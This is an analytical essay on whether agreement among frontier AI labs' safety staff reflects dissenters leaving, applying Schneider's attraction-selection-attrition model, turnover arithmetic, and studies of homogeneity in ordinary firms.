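# Do AI Safety Staff Agree with Their Labs Because Dissenters Left? The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model and the Evidence

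## Schneider's model and the question about AI safety staff

The attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) model is a theory in organizational psychology about why people in the same organization tend to resemble one another. Benjamin Schneider, an American industrial psychologist, developed it in the early 1980s and gave it its best-known form in a 1987 article, "The People Make the Place". According to Schneider, people apply to organizations that suit them, organizations hire applicants who resemble their existing staff, and people who don't fit leave. Over time, these choices make the workforce more alike than the population it came from, even if nobody who stayed has changed.

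That last possibility matters for the companies that build advanced AI. They employ people to reduce the dangers of AI, and many of those people support their employer's decision to build it, or at least do not publicly oppose it. An outsider would see the same agreement if the dissatisfied staff had already left, so it may be less reassuring than it looks, even though it comes from the people who seem best placed to judge.

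### How the cycle works

When Schneider began writing on the subject, his colleagues mostly explained behaviour at work by features of the situation, such as the technology, the pay system and the boss's style. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, objected that the laboratory experiments behind this view assign people to situations at random, which almost never happens in working life. People choose their workplaces and leave them. Much of what looks like the influence of a workplace may therefore come from the kind of people who chose it.

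The cycle starts with a founder. The founder's goals settle what the organization does, and the structures and routines that grow up around those goals carry the founder's outlook forward. (When Schneider, Harold Goldstein and D. Brent Smith updated the model in 1995, they could cite only indirect support for this lasting influence. They had some direct evidence that organizations grow more alike inside.)

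Outsiders then decide whether the organization is a place for them, a step called attraction. In *People Management in Work Organizations*, Schneider (2020) gives the example that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into the two occupations. He explains the failed merger of Chrysler and Mercedes in the same way, though that is an anecdote and there are other possible explanations.

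Selection comes next, and it can narrow the range of people a firm hires without anyone intending it. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, pointed to firms' ordinary habits of returning to the same universities each year and applying the same tests with the same minimum scores. Each habit is defensible on its own, but together they restrict who gets in.

Applicants and organizations both make mistakes at this stage, because neither can learn much about the other before the first day of work. Attrition corrects these mistakes when newcomers find out what the organization is like and those who fit badly leave. In his 1982 paper, Schneider noted that most people who quit do so early, and he expected young organizations to lose more people than old, settled ones.

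Each turn of the cycle narrows the range further because the people who remain are the ones the next applicants see, and they also conduct the interviews. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a teaching summary, gives the example of a start-up founded by engineers who like taking risks. Similar engineers apply and interview well because they sound like the team. Cautious recruits feel out of place and leave within a year. Five years later, the company needs careful operators and doesn't understand why it fails to attract them.

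The model's main prediction, which Schneider and his co-authors called the "homogeneity hypothesis," is that members of one organization grow more alike over time than people drawn at random. Psychologists who tested it in ordinary firms got mixed results.

Schneider saw the resulting similarity among staff as a danger. *Work Context Interactions, Work Climate and Turnover* (Schneider, 1983) summarizes his earlier argument that the cycle can leave an organization in a narrow niche and lead to its decay. Similar people notice similar things and prefer similar responses, so a change in the outside world may catch all of them unprepared. As Bretz and colleagues describe his argument, the organization stagnates, then declines, then ceases to exist. Schneider proposed recruiting and keeping some newcomers who reject the organization's norms and push it to change.

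His later advice is somewhat at odds with this. In 2020 Schneider recommended hiring and retaining people who fit the job, the way the organization works and its leaders' strategic goals. A manager could follow both recommendations only by finding people who share the goals but dispute the customs, which is harder when a critic disputes the goal itself. No one has shown that the danger is real, either. Billsberry, Talbot and colleagues (2010) complained in *Book review of 'the people make the place'* that after more than twenty years of research there was still little data on whether homogeneity helps or harms organizations.

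### Frontier labs and their strategy

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff work mainly on reducing the risks of AI rather than on making models more capable. They test new models for dangerous abilities, study how to make a model do what its developers intend, and build systems to detect when a model does not.

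The heads of all three companies have said publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity. They build it anyway, and the usual justification is that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any one company abstains, so it is better for careful people to be among the builders. On this view, a company at the frontier can study the newest models and has some influence over rivals and governments, which it would lose by dropping out. "Lab strategy" here means building frontier AI oneself in order to influence how safely the industry builds it. Critics of this strategy reply that every additional competitor speeds up the race that its defenders take for granted.

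In Schneider's terms the strategy is a founder's goal, and anyone thinking of applying knows about it. Applied here, his warning is that if the argument for staying in the race stopped being sound, a lab whose staff all accepted it might have nobody left to say so.

### Three beliefs that pass for one

"Agreement with the lab" can refer to at least three different beliefs:

- that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe;
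- that one's own lab should be at the frontier;
- that the lab's safeguards are adequate for the models it trains and releases.

People can combine views about AI's danger, their lab's strategy and its safeguards in almost any way. One researcher might think AI is so dangerous that the lab should stop. Another might accept the lab's decision to compete, consider its safeguards poor, and stay to improve them. A third might not worry about the safeguards because the danger seems remote. Even if all staff agree that AI is dangerous, it doesn't follow that they support the lab's strategy, since many of the labs' fiercest critics are equally worried.

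The ASA cycle probably acts on the three beliefs at different points. People who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to apply for a safety job, so safety staff are likely to agree about it from their first day. Applicants can also decide beforehand whether a given lab should be at the frontier. But AURA Lab notes that labour markets restrict where people can apply, so joining an organization is not always a free expression of preference. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a researcher who wants to work on them may join one despite serious doubts about its strategy. Outsiders know relatively little about a lab's safeguards, so most people must judge them after they join. If departures filter opinion, the effect should be clearest there.

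### Seven explanations of agreement

Attrition is an appealing explanation for why safety staff agree with their labs, particularly since OpenAI lost about half of its long-term safety staff in 2024. There are several other explanations, and each predicts something different about people who leave, people who have just joined and people who have stayed for years.

| Explanation | Leavers | Newcomers | Long-serving staff |
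|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction: supporters of the strategy apply | Hold much the same views as stayers | Agree before they apply | Agree no more than newcomers do |
| Hiring: the lab chooses supporters | Hold much the same views as stayers | Agree more than the applicants the lab rejected | Agree no more than newcomers do |
| Attrition: dissenters go | Disagreed more than stayers, and did so before leaving | Hold mixed views | Agree more than newcomers, though no individual has changed |
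| Persuasion: evidence or argument changes minds | Resemble stayers, unless the unpersuaded quit | Hold mixed views | Have changed their minds and can give the reason |
| Socialization: colleagues, incentives or habit change minds | May drift back after leaving | Hold mixed views | Have moved towards the views of their team, with no new evidence to account for it |
| Silence: dissenters stay and keep quiet | Voice objections they already held | Learn quickly what not to say | Agree more in public than in private |
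| Shared access to good evidence: insiders know more | Continue to agree after leaving | Change their views soon after seeing internal information | Agree most where inside knowledge matters |

Persuasion and shared evidence overlap, but they have different implications for an outsider. A clever colleague can persuade people with a bad argument, whereas the shared-evidence explanation makes the stronger claim that the labs have information that would convince most reasonable people. If that claim is true, the agreement of safety staff is expert testimony in favour of the strategy. If attrition explains their agreement, it is much weaker testimony, because the people who would have spoken against the strategy have left. Judging the whole group by those who remain would be survivorship bias. The leavers were not necessarily right, however. Some may have left because they saw the internal evidence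 and drew the opposite conclusion from it, and others may have misjudged it.

A single survey of current staff could hardly separate these explanations. If it found that people with five years at a lab support the strategy more than people with five months, the cause could be attrition, persuasion, socialization or slow exposure to good evidence. It could even be attraction, if the earliest recruits were keener from the start than later ones. Schneider raised a similar problem in 1982 about a finding from ordinary workplaces that long-term employees have more positive attitudes to their jobs. One possible explanation is that people talk themselves into liking where they work. Schneider offered self-selection as an alternative, in which the people who disliked the job had left before the survey. He did not test the two explanations against each other. That would require questioning the same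 people at two points in time, or having a record of what leavers thought before they left.

Staff may also seem to agree because they keep their disagreements to themselves. When a researcher resigns and then publishes a criticism of the lab, the criticism alone does not show whether they had argued the point internally for years or never mentioned it. If they had argued it, their departure fits attrition, and those who stayed could sincerely agree with the lab. If they had never mentioned it, that suggests some of those who stayed are also keeping quiet, and the lab contains less agreement than it appears to.

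Anyone who starts from Schneider's model can easily underrate socialization. *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) lists among the model's intellectual foundations the psychologist Theodore Newcomb's 1930s study of an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition. Many students from conservative families adopted liberal attitudes there to win their classmates' acceptance. The study belongs among the model's foundations because it shows people wanting to be among similar others, but these students became similar by changing their attitudes, without leaving the college.

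The processes also affect one another. Schneider cites a ten-year study by the sociologists Jeylan Mortimer and Jon Lorence, who found that rewarding work strengthened the same values that had led people to choose it. He adds that selection can shape the methods of socialization. His example is police departments, which give military-style training to recruits, many of whom have already served in the military. A lab might attract people half-convinced of its strategy, convince them fully, and lose the few who resist. If so, several explanations would be correct at once, and researchers would need to estimate how much each contributes to a given belief.

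### From personality to belief

Another reason for caution is that applying Schneider's model to beliefs about AI extends it, since he did not design it for opinions about company strategy. Jackson and Chung (2008) observe in *The People Make the Place Complicated* that he consistently treated psychological attributes such as personality and interests as what drives the cycle. Researchers have mostly tested the model that way too. Of the four studies of the homogeneity hypothesis that Billsberry reviews, three measured personality, and the other measured characteristics such as age, education and military experience.

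The extension is reasonable. Schneider and his co-authors made a similar one in 1995, when they wrote that their predictions should hold for demographic differences as well as personality. Which similarities count is also still an open question. Billsberry and colleagues note that researchers have studied personality, values and goals, and ask what other forms of psychological similarity might matter. Some of the oldest evidence behind the model also directly concerns opinions. In the "bogus stranger" experiments that Billsberry describes, psychologists gave participants the supposed attitudes of someone they had never met. Participants' liking for the stranger rose linearly with the proportion of attitudes they shared. If shared opinions make people like a stranger more, a deep disagreement about whether their employer should exist in its present form could plausibly drive colleagues apart.

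Schneider's model is harder to apply to beliefs than to personalities, because beliefs change much more easily. Schneider's 1982 paper cites research in which people's vocational interests stayed remarkably stable over thirty years or more. When traits are that stable, a workforce that grows more alike has almost certainly done so because of who joined and who left. The same inference doesn't hold for beliefs, because a safety researcher can change their mind about a lab's safeguards in a week, after a single good or bad test result.

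## How departures alone can raise agreement

When a lab's safety staff come to agree with it, the lab may have convinced them, or those who disagreed may have left. Researchers can separate these causes with simple arithmetic if they have a record of who held which view at two dates.

### Splitting a change into its parts

Suppose someone asks every member of a safety team whether they support the lab's strategy, and asks again two years later. Some members leave in between and others join. The stayers are the people who answer both times. The change in the share of the team who support the strategy equals the sum of these differences:

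- change among stayers: the stayers' final share minus the stayers' initial share;
- exit: the stayers' initial share minus the whole team's initial share;
- entry: the whole team's final share minus the stayers' final share.

Adding the terms cancels the stayers' figures and leaves the team's final share minus its initial share. The result therefore holds exactly for any team, regardless of why people left or changed their minds.

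The exit term depends only on the answers to the first survey. It equals the fraction of the original team who left, multiplied by the gap in initial support between stayers and leavers. Exit can therefore raise agreement a lot only if many people leave and they were much more doubtful than those who stayed. If a tenth of the team leaves, exit cannot raise support by more than ten percentage points, even if every leaver was a doubter. If half the team leaves for reasons unrelated to the strategy, the exit term will probably be close to zero.

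### Two histories with the same ending

In a hypothetical team of 30 people, 18 (60%) support the lab's strategy and 12 doubt it. The opinions are invented, but the team's size comes from OpenAI, whose staff working on long-term safety reportedly fell from about 30 to 16. Fourteen people then leave. In history A, almost all the doubters leave and nobody changes their mind. In history B, supporters and doubters leave at similar rates, and five of the remaining doubters come to support the strategy.

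| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who leave | 3 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Doubters who leave | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| What the 16 stayers thought at the start | 15 for, 1 against (93.75%) | 10 for, 6 against (62.5%) |
| Stayers who come round | 0 | 5 |
| What the stayers think at the end | 15 for, 1 against (93.75%) | 15 for, 1 against (93.75%) |
| Exit term | +33.75 points | +2.5 points |
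| Change among stayers | 0 | +31.25 points |

A journalist who interviewed all 16 remaining staff could not tell from their current views which history had taken place. Counting departures would not help either, because there are 14 in both. The journalist would have to find out what the leavers thought before they left (11 of the 14 were doubters in history A, against 6 in history B) or what the stayers used to think. Asking the stayers is easier, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

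Public statements are a poor substitute for this information. Suppose that in history B the six doubters each published a critical essay when they left, while the eight supporters left to found start-ups and published nothing. Anyone who counted essays would conclude that only the doubters had left, as in history A.

Smaller differences in leaving rates take a long time to have much effect. Each round of departures multiplies the ratio of supporters to doubters by the fraction of supporters who stay divided by the fraction of doubters who stay. If 10% of supporters and 20% of doubters leave each year and nobody joins, support rises from 60% to only 73% in five years.

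### New hires, and changes of mind before leaving

If the lab then hires 10 supporters and 4 doubters, the team returns to 30 people and support falls from 93.75% to 83.3% (25 of 30). The entry term is about −10.4 points in both histories, and the overall rise since the first survey shrinks to 23.3 points.

The lab may have preferred supporters even though the entry term is negative. The term compares newcomers with stayers, who were nearly unanimous, and doesn't account for the applicants the lab turned down. If only half the applicants supported the strategy, a lab that hired 10 supporters and 4 doubters was favouring supporters.

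The entry term can also reflect attrition. Schneider noted that most people who quit do so early, and someone who joins after the first survey and quits before the second appears in neither. For example, the lab might have hired ten supporters and ten doubters, then lost six of the doubters within months, leaving the 14 newcomers. Early departures would then explain the whole imbalance among the newcomers. More frequent surveys would include most of the people who leave early.

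A harder problem is that people may change their minds before they leave. *Enculturation Trajectories*, a study of 10.24 million internal emails at a midsized technology firm, used employees' language to track how well they fitted the firm's culture. Among employees who had adapted successfully, fit tended to decline before a voluntary departure. Writing like one's colleagues is different from agreeing with a strategy, but if opinions follow the same pattern, the exit term can have the wrong sign.

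Suppose six of the 18 supporters lose faith in the strategy and resign, and nothing else changes. That leaves 12 supporters and 12 doubters. According to the formula, exit lowered support from 60% to 50%, because the six counted as supporters at the first survey. But if they had lost faith and stayed, support would have fallen to 40%, so their resignations left it 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. To measure this effect, a researcher would need to know what people thought shortly before they left, as well as at the start.

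### What a stayer's endorsement is worth

The strength of an endorsement as evidence for an outsider depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the endorsement is if the strategy is good than if it is bad.

Suppose 80% of safety staff would endorse a good strategy and 40% would endorse a bad one, with the rest expressing doubt in each case. Before anyone leaves, an endorsement from a randomly chosen member favours "good" by 2 to 1 (80% versus 40%). An expression of doubt favours "bad" by 3 to 1 (60% versus 20%).

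Then suppose that 20% of supporters and 80% of doubters leave. Out of 100 staff at each lab, 64 supporters and 4 doubters remain if the strategy is good, and 32 supporters and 12 doubters remain if it is bad. So 94% of stayers endorse the good strategy, but 73% endorse the bad one. A stayer's endorsement is now only about 1.3 times as likely if the strategy is good as if it is bad.

After the departures, a remaining employee's doubt is stronger evidence that the strategy is bad. Doubters make up about 6% of the stayers at the lab with the good strategy and 27% at the lab with the bad one, so an expression of doubt favours "bad" by about 4.6 to 1, up from 3 to 1. The ratio rises because doubters are much rarer among the stayers if the strategy is good, not because the people who remain are braver or more insightful.

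The exit rate is also evidence about whether a lab's strategy is good. With these numbers, 32% of staff leave a lab with a good strategy and 56% leave a lab with a bad one. The table shows how each kind of evidence changes as doubters become more likely to leave, with the exit rate for supporters held at 20%.

| Doubters who leave | A stayer's endorsement favours "good" by | A stayer's doubt favours "bad" by | Staff who leave if the strategy is good | Staff who leave if it is bad |
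|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 26% | 38% |
| 80% | 1.3 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 32% | 56% |
| 100% | 1.0 to 1 | no doubters remain | 36% | 68% |

When dissenters leave, a remaining employee's endorsement becomes weaker evidence that the lab's strategy is good, but the fact that the employee stayed supplies the rest of the evidence. With the 20% and 80% leaving rates, staff are about 1.5 times as likely to stay at a lab with a good strategy as at one with a bad strategy, and those who stay are about 1.3 times as likely to endorse it. Multiplying the two gives the original ratio of 2 to 1, so counting endorsements while ignoring departures misses part of the evidence.

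The error grows with the size of the team. Take the 16 people at the end of the example, 15 for and one against. Someone who treated them as a random sample would conclude that their views favour "good" by almost 11,000 to 1. Allowing for the fact that they are all stayers cuts this to about 10 to 1, and adding the information that 14 of the original 30 left cuts it to about 4 to 1. If the outsider then learned that the original team had split 18 to 12, the evidence from those first opinions would favour "bad" by about 2 to 1. (The split was the same in history B, but there the five later conversions might count as further evidence, depending on what caused them.)

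These figures rest on strong assumptions:

- each person judges the strategy independently;
- whether they leave depends only on their opinion of it;
- nobody joins or changes their mind;
- everyone answers honestly;
- the outsider knows all the percentages.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. *A potential problem with group epistemics*, an essay on a personal website, describes how people treat one another's beliefs as new evidence when those beliefs rest partly on the same facts. If all 30 staff formed their opinions by reading one set of test results, their endorsements together might be little stronger evidence than a single endorsement. The figure of 11,000 to 1 would then be far too high even if nobody had left.

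The exit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have left anyway. A rival offering enormous salaries could empty a team whose members all admired the strategy. In the calculation, a stayer's endorsement weakens when doubters are less likely to stay than supporters. If both groups are equally likely to take the rival's offer, an endorsement from someone who turns it down is still worth 2 to 1.

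### How firms come to share beliefs

This section has so far taken leaving rates as given. Economists and sociologists have also built models in which hiring, learning and leaving affect one another, and several of these produce agreement that nobody intended.

Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, starts with people who disagree about which course of action will work. They prefer to work with others who share their beliefs, because they expect those others to make the right decisions. Managers therefore screen for like-minded employees, and employees choose firms whose managers they agree with. Employees then learn from shared experience under the manager's direction, which brings their beliefs even closer together.

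The model predicts that agreement is strongest among a firm's key employees, and stronger in firms that are long established and successful, leave big decisions to their staff, and have a manager with strong convictions. Much of that description fits a frontier lab, where founders have firm views about AI and researchers make consequential choices. The model therefore predicts agreement at such a lab even if its founders are wrong. Van den Steen also found that culture persists despite turnover, so a mixture of opinions may not return even after a whole cohort leaves.

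Van den Steen uses the model to argue that strong cultures and good performance may go together because success strengthens a firm's culture, rather than because a strong culture makes the firm perform well, as is commonly claimed. Similarly, if a lab made a great deal of money, its staff might increasingly agree with its strategy, although revenue is poor evidence that the strategy is making AI safer.

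The model only partly describes safety staff because it deals with disagreement about what will work. Some people object to building frontier AI on moral grounds and would object even if the plan were likely to succeed. In the model, sorting and learning both raise agreement. This explains why agreement is unsurprising, but someone who observed it could not tell how much came from each.

What people say at work may also differ from what they believe. In a later working paper, *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) examined why people sometimes enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and preferences. They found that such norms are more likely in attractive organizations. Frontier labs are attractive to many researchers because they offer high pay and access to models that few others can study. If stated support rises among their long-serving staff,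 the reason could therefore be partly that staff have become more cautious about what they say. The decomposition would record this as a change among stayers, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The sociologists J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll gave turnover a larger role. Their *Culture and Demography in Organizations* uses computer simulation to explore a single model of hiring, socialization and employee turnover, an early version of which they published in 1991. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they accept the culture that management wants, and the average score changes as people join, influence one another and leave. In the 1991 simulations, organizations could keep a stable culture even with high turnover.

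Carroll's interest in the subject was partly practical. An article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006) describes commentators who predict that one merger will succeed because the two firms have similar cultures, and another because the cultures are different and complement each other. Harrison and Carroll wanted to replace such talk with quantities that an analyst could vary one at a time, including the firms' growth rates, hiring selectivity, extent of socialization and turnover rates.

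A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why the different quantities matter. Suppose a team stays the same size, 10% of its supporters and 30% of its doubters leave each year, and 60% of their replacements are supporters. If nobody ever changes their mind, support will settle at about 82%. It goes no higher because some of each year's recruits are doubters. But support would settle at the same level if everyone left at the same rate of 20% a year and about a quarter of the doubters stayed and became supporters each year. So we can't tell what caused a stable level of agreement from the level alone, any more than we could from a single survey. Jackson and Chung make a related point about Schneider's model, writing that competing forces push organizations towards variety as well as similarity.

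The main weakness of Harrison and Carroll's approach here is that it reduces culture to one number per person. A researcher who is convinced that AI is dangerous, and equally convinced that the lab should stop building it, might get the same middling score as a colleague who is lukewarm about everything, even though the researcher might be much more likely to leave.

### When turnover keeps disagreement alive

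Turnover can also keep an organization from becoming too uniform. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization whose members try to understand an outside world with 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members has either a belief or no belief about each feature. The organization also has a "code", its official set of beliefs, which starts out blank.

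In each round, people adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, which represents socialization. The code in turn shifts towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs are currently more accurate than its own. This continues until everyone's beliefs match the code's. The agreement is then permanent, but some of the shared beliefs may be false.

In March's model, fast socialization leads to worse final knowledge than slow socialization. The organization's code can learn only from people whose beliefs differ from it, so when newcomers conform at once, anything they were right about is lost before the code can adopt it. Final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from members who conformed slowly. But slow learners know less in the meantime, while fast learners benefit from what the slow ones contribute, so March saw no obvious reason for anyone to volunteer to conform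 slowly.

March then added turnover. In each round, every member had the same chance of leaving, whatever they believed, and newcomers with random beliefs replaced those who left. This turnover reduced the code's knowledge when socialization was slow, but a moderate amount increased it when socialization was fast. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge was less likely to duplicate what was already in the code.

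Turnover helped most when reality changed. March gave each feature of reality a 2% chance of reversing in every round. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first, then fell to chance level, because a group in complete agreement had no way to notice the changes. When a tenth of the members left in each round, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely. This resembles Schneider's fear that a uniform organization will miss a change in its surroundings.

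*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* later added several features of real organizations to March's simulation. Low levels of turnover still helped, and they offset some of the harm from strong socialization.

The benefit of turnover in March's simulation may not carry over to safety teams, because it depends on two assumptions that don't hold in Schneider's model. In the simulation, doubters are no more likely to leave than anyone else, and the organization does not prefer recruits who share its views. March warned that the second assumption matters, because turnover would be much less useful if leavers were replaced with people closer to the code. If doubters leave and supporters replace them, turnover reduces the variety of views instead of adding to it.

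The simulation also gives its members less access to evidence than real safety staff have, because they learn about reality only through the code. Safety staff run experiments on the models their labs build, and a bad enough result could break a consensus from inside. How often that happens depends on whether the results bear on the belief in question. It is harder to design a test that would show whether the lab should exist than one that can show a safeguard fails.

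### What departures do to the people who stay

Departures can change a group's average opinion without changing the mind of anyone who stays, but they also take away allies and arguments. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with an organization can either leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively, so easy exit can remove the criticism that might have repaired the organization.

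Hirschman's best-known case was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. Hirschman argued that the most demanding customers could easily switch to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have fought for better service. Its managers could ignore the lost business because the state covered their losses. A lab is in a similar position if it can easily replace departing researchers, but not if it depends on a few specialists who are hard to replace.

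Hirschman also gave reasons to expect some dissenters to stay. The threat to leave can give a complaint force, so a critic who might resign has more influence than one who clearly never will. Resigning also can't fully free anyone from the effects of an organization whose actions affect everyone. A researcher who leaves a lab because its models are dangerous is still exposed to that danger, and may worry that the lab will be more careless without them. Such a researcher may stay because things are getting worse.

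When a critic leaves a lab, the critics who remain can become more vocal, so exit does not always weaken voice. Hirschman argued in 1993 that emigration and street protest had reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989. Similarly, people who leave a lab can publish criticisms that they could not have published as employees, and their former colleagues can use these in arguments with management.

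The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, suggested that departures can make a group more extreme. The name comes from a technique for cooling a gas, in which physicists hold atoms in a trap with walls low enough that only unusually fast ones escape. Each escaping atom takes more than the average energy with it, so the remaining gas is colder even if none of its atoms slowed down.

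Yudkowsky used this to explain why some groups become more fervent after an embarrassing failure. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. People who have given up their homes and savings for a belief can't bear to admit that it was false, so each of them comes to believe it more strongly. Yudkowsky proposed that the sceptical members might leave first, which would make the group more fervent on average even if no individual's belief had strengthened. In the terms used above, evaporative cooling begins as an exit effect, whereas dissonance is a change among stayers.

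In a second stage, after the moderates have gone, undecided members hear arguments from only one side and may change their minds. Yudkowsky thought this might have happened among followers of the novelist Ayn Rand after a scandal split the movement. He also described a mailing list where a few left-wing members insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left and most of the others stopped posting, so the discussion moved to the left.

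This second stage complicates the comparison between histories A and B. In history B, six doubters leave and five others later come to agree with the strategy. The decomposition attributes 2.5 points of the rise in agreement to exit and 31.25 to change among stayers. But those five may have given in because their allies had gone and nobody was still arguing against the strategy. If so, the departures caused most of the rise even in history B. To find out, a researcher would need to know why the five changed their minds and whether they would have done so if the six had stayed.

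One reader of the essay guessed that the effect is real but smaller than that of cognitive dissonance. Another, who identified with Rand's philosophy, thought that her followers had split into two groups with different ideas of the philosophy, rather than into fanatics and moderates. A third pointed out that the physical analogy is reversed, since the cooler members of human groups find it easier to leave.

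How much departures can raise agreement depends on how many people leave. *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example*, a 2011 discussion on the same website, was about a polygamous American sect whose leader was in prison for life and whose rules had become much stricter. Only 1% of the members had left. By the formula for the exit term, losing 1% of a group can raise the share who hold a belief by at most one percentage point, so departures alone could not explain much. The leader's orders or the pressure on those who stayed must have had a larger effect. If half a team leaves, the same formula allows a far larger increase in agreement.

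Yudkowsky's evidence is also thin. It consists of anecdotes, and the most famous one is disputed. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a small group who expected flying saucers to rescue them from a flood. One member walked out as soon as the saucers failed to appear, and Yudkowsky only guessed that this person had been a moderating influence. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) used archival papers to argue that the book misrepresented the group and that its members largely abandoned the belief afterwards. If Kelly is right, evaporative cooling is no longer needed to explain this case, though it could still occur elsewhere.

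Yudkowsky advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. Once a group expels its most extreme critic, the next most critical person becomes the odd one out. An articulate person who disagrees with everything also makes milder disagreement look normal. One reader suspected that a single habitual critic would instead serve as a warning and discourage others from speaking. Hirschman had noticed something similar in the American government during the Vietnam War. Officials who opposed the war stayed on as recognized dissenters, and colleagues who knew in advance what these officials would say could feel they had heard the other side and carry on as before.

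## Tests of the model in ordinary firms

Schneider, Smith and colleagues ran the first comprehensive test of the homogeneity hypothesis in *Personality and organizations* (1998). They compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations in a wide range of industries. The managers had taken the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire with four scales: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition (a preference for concrete facts or for patterns), thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving (a preference for settled plans or for open options). Some psychologists consider it unfit for serious research, though its scales overlap with four of the five traits that most psychologists now use, the "Big Five" of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

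Managers' scores differed between organizations by more than chance would produce, even after allowing for industry. A later European replication, *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, puts the American effect at 24% of the variance (a measure of spread) in scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. If 24% of the variance lies between firms, the standard deviation inside a typical firm is about 13% smaller than among managers in general.

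This snapshot, like a single survey of lab staff, can't show which part of Schneider's cycle made the managers alike, or whether their firms were growing more uniform. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) adds that the usual statistical test compares firms' average scores. Two firms can have clearly different averages even if each employs almost every kind of person.

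The European replication gave the same questionnaire to 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 countries and found much smaller differences between organizations. The organization accounted for between 0.3% and 4.1% of the variance, depending on the scale, while differences between individuals accounted for at least 92%. If the organization accounts for 4% of the variance, the standard deviation inside a firm is only 2% smaller than outside it. Part of the gap between the two results may arise because the American figure combines four scales. On one common definition, a combined figure of 24% corresponds to about 7% on each scale.

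The European researchers also checked whether each organization's managers were more alike than people answering at random. About 11% of organizations passed this test on two of the scales, and 34% and 39% passed on the other two. However, the average organization supplied 17 managers, and groups that small can fail a strict test even if their members are somewhat alike. An earlier study of 1,103 managers, *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations*, also measured agreement directly. It found that members of most groups were alike on most scales, and the main exception was the scale for sensing or intuition.

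Comparing newcomers with long-serving staff comes closer to testing change over time. Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, did this with 87 women who managed shops for a chain of booksellers. Managers with more than five years' service were more alike than those with less than 18 months on three of the four scales and less alike on extraversion, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. Denton also compared 15 sales districts and found that those with longer-serving managers were more uniform on judging or perceiving but more varied on extraversion. With so few managers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and the company may have hired different kinds of people in different years.

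### Choosing an employer

Bretz and colleagues tested attraction by itself, in an experiment with 211 university students, most of whom were about to graduate. Each student watched two five-minute videos of job interviews. One company paid and promoted people for individual performance, while the other offered profit-sharing, long-term employment and few distinctions of rank. The students read that the companies had similar reputations, locations and salaries. They received an imaginary job offer from each and had to accept one.

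If people choose employers that suit them, students with a strong need for achievement should have preferred the first company, and those with a strong need for companionship the second. The students who chose the first company did score slightly higher on need for achievement (56.1 against 53.9), but the difference explained only 1.5% of the variance and was not statistically significant. Need for companionship made no difference. Together, the 14 needs the researchers measured predicted 60% of the choices, which was not reliably better than guessing. Students who chose the same company were also about as varied as the whole group.

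Many of these students had never held a full-time job, and a bonus scheme is a weak reason to prefer one employer to another. A frontier lab's strategy is a stronger reason, so attraction could have a larger effect at these labs than in the experiment.

### Who leaves

Attrition is easier to study in company records. In *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, Bretz and Dreher (1990) reanalysed data that Dreher and Cowan had published in 1983. A multinational oil company had hired 529 managers, professionals and technical staff between 1964 and 1966 and tested their personalities within two years. After 15 years, 174 of them still worked there. Most of the others had left by choice. If people who fit badly leave, the 174 who stayed should have had more similar personalities than the original 529, or a different average profile.

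Bretz and Dreher found no reliable change in the average or the spread of any of the ten traits tested. The standard deviation of sociability, for instance, was 4.87 in the original intake and 4.84 among those who stayed. They concluded that personality had little or nothing to do with leaving, and that their sample was large enough to detect virtually any effect.

That conclusion was too strong. They compared the whole intake with the people who remained after each wave of departures, so all four groups included the same 174 stayers, which made the groups look alike. The published averages allow a direct comparison of stayers with leavers. On a scale from critical and fault-finding to cooperative and tolerant, the stayers averaged 22.6 and the leavers about 21.2. A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 comparisons, so it is hard to dismiss even after allowing for the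 ten traits tested.

The fault-finders were therefore more likely to leave, though not by much. Whether someone stayed or left accounted for less than 2% of the variance in this trait. Even after two-thirds of the intake had left, the average among those who remained had moved by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Having a critical temperament is also different from objecting to what the company does, although it is probably the closest of the ten traits to a willingness to dissent.

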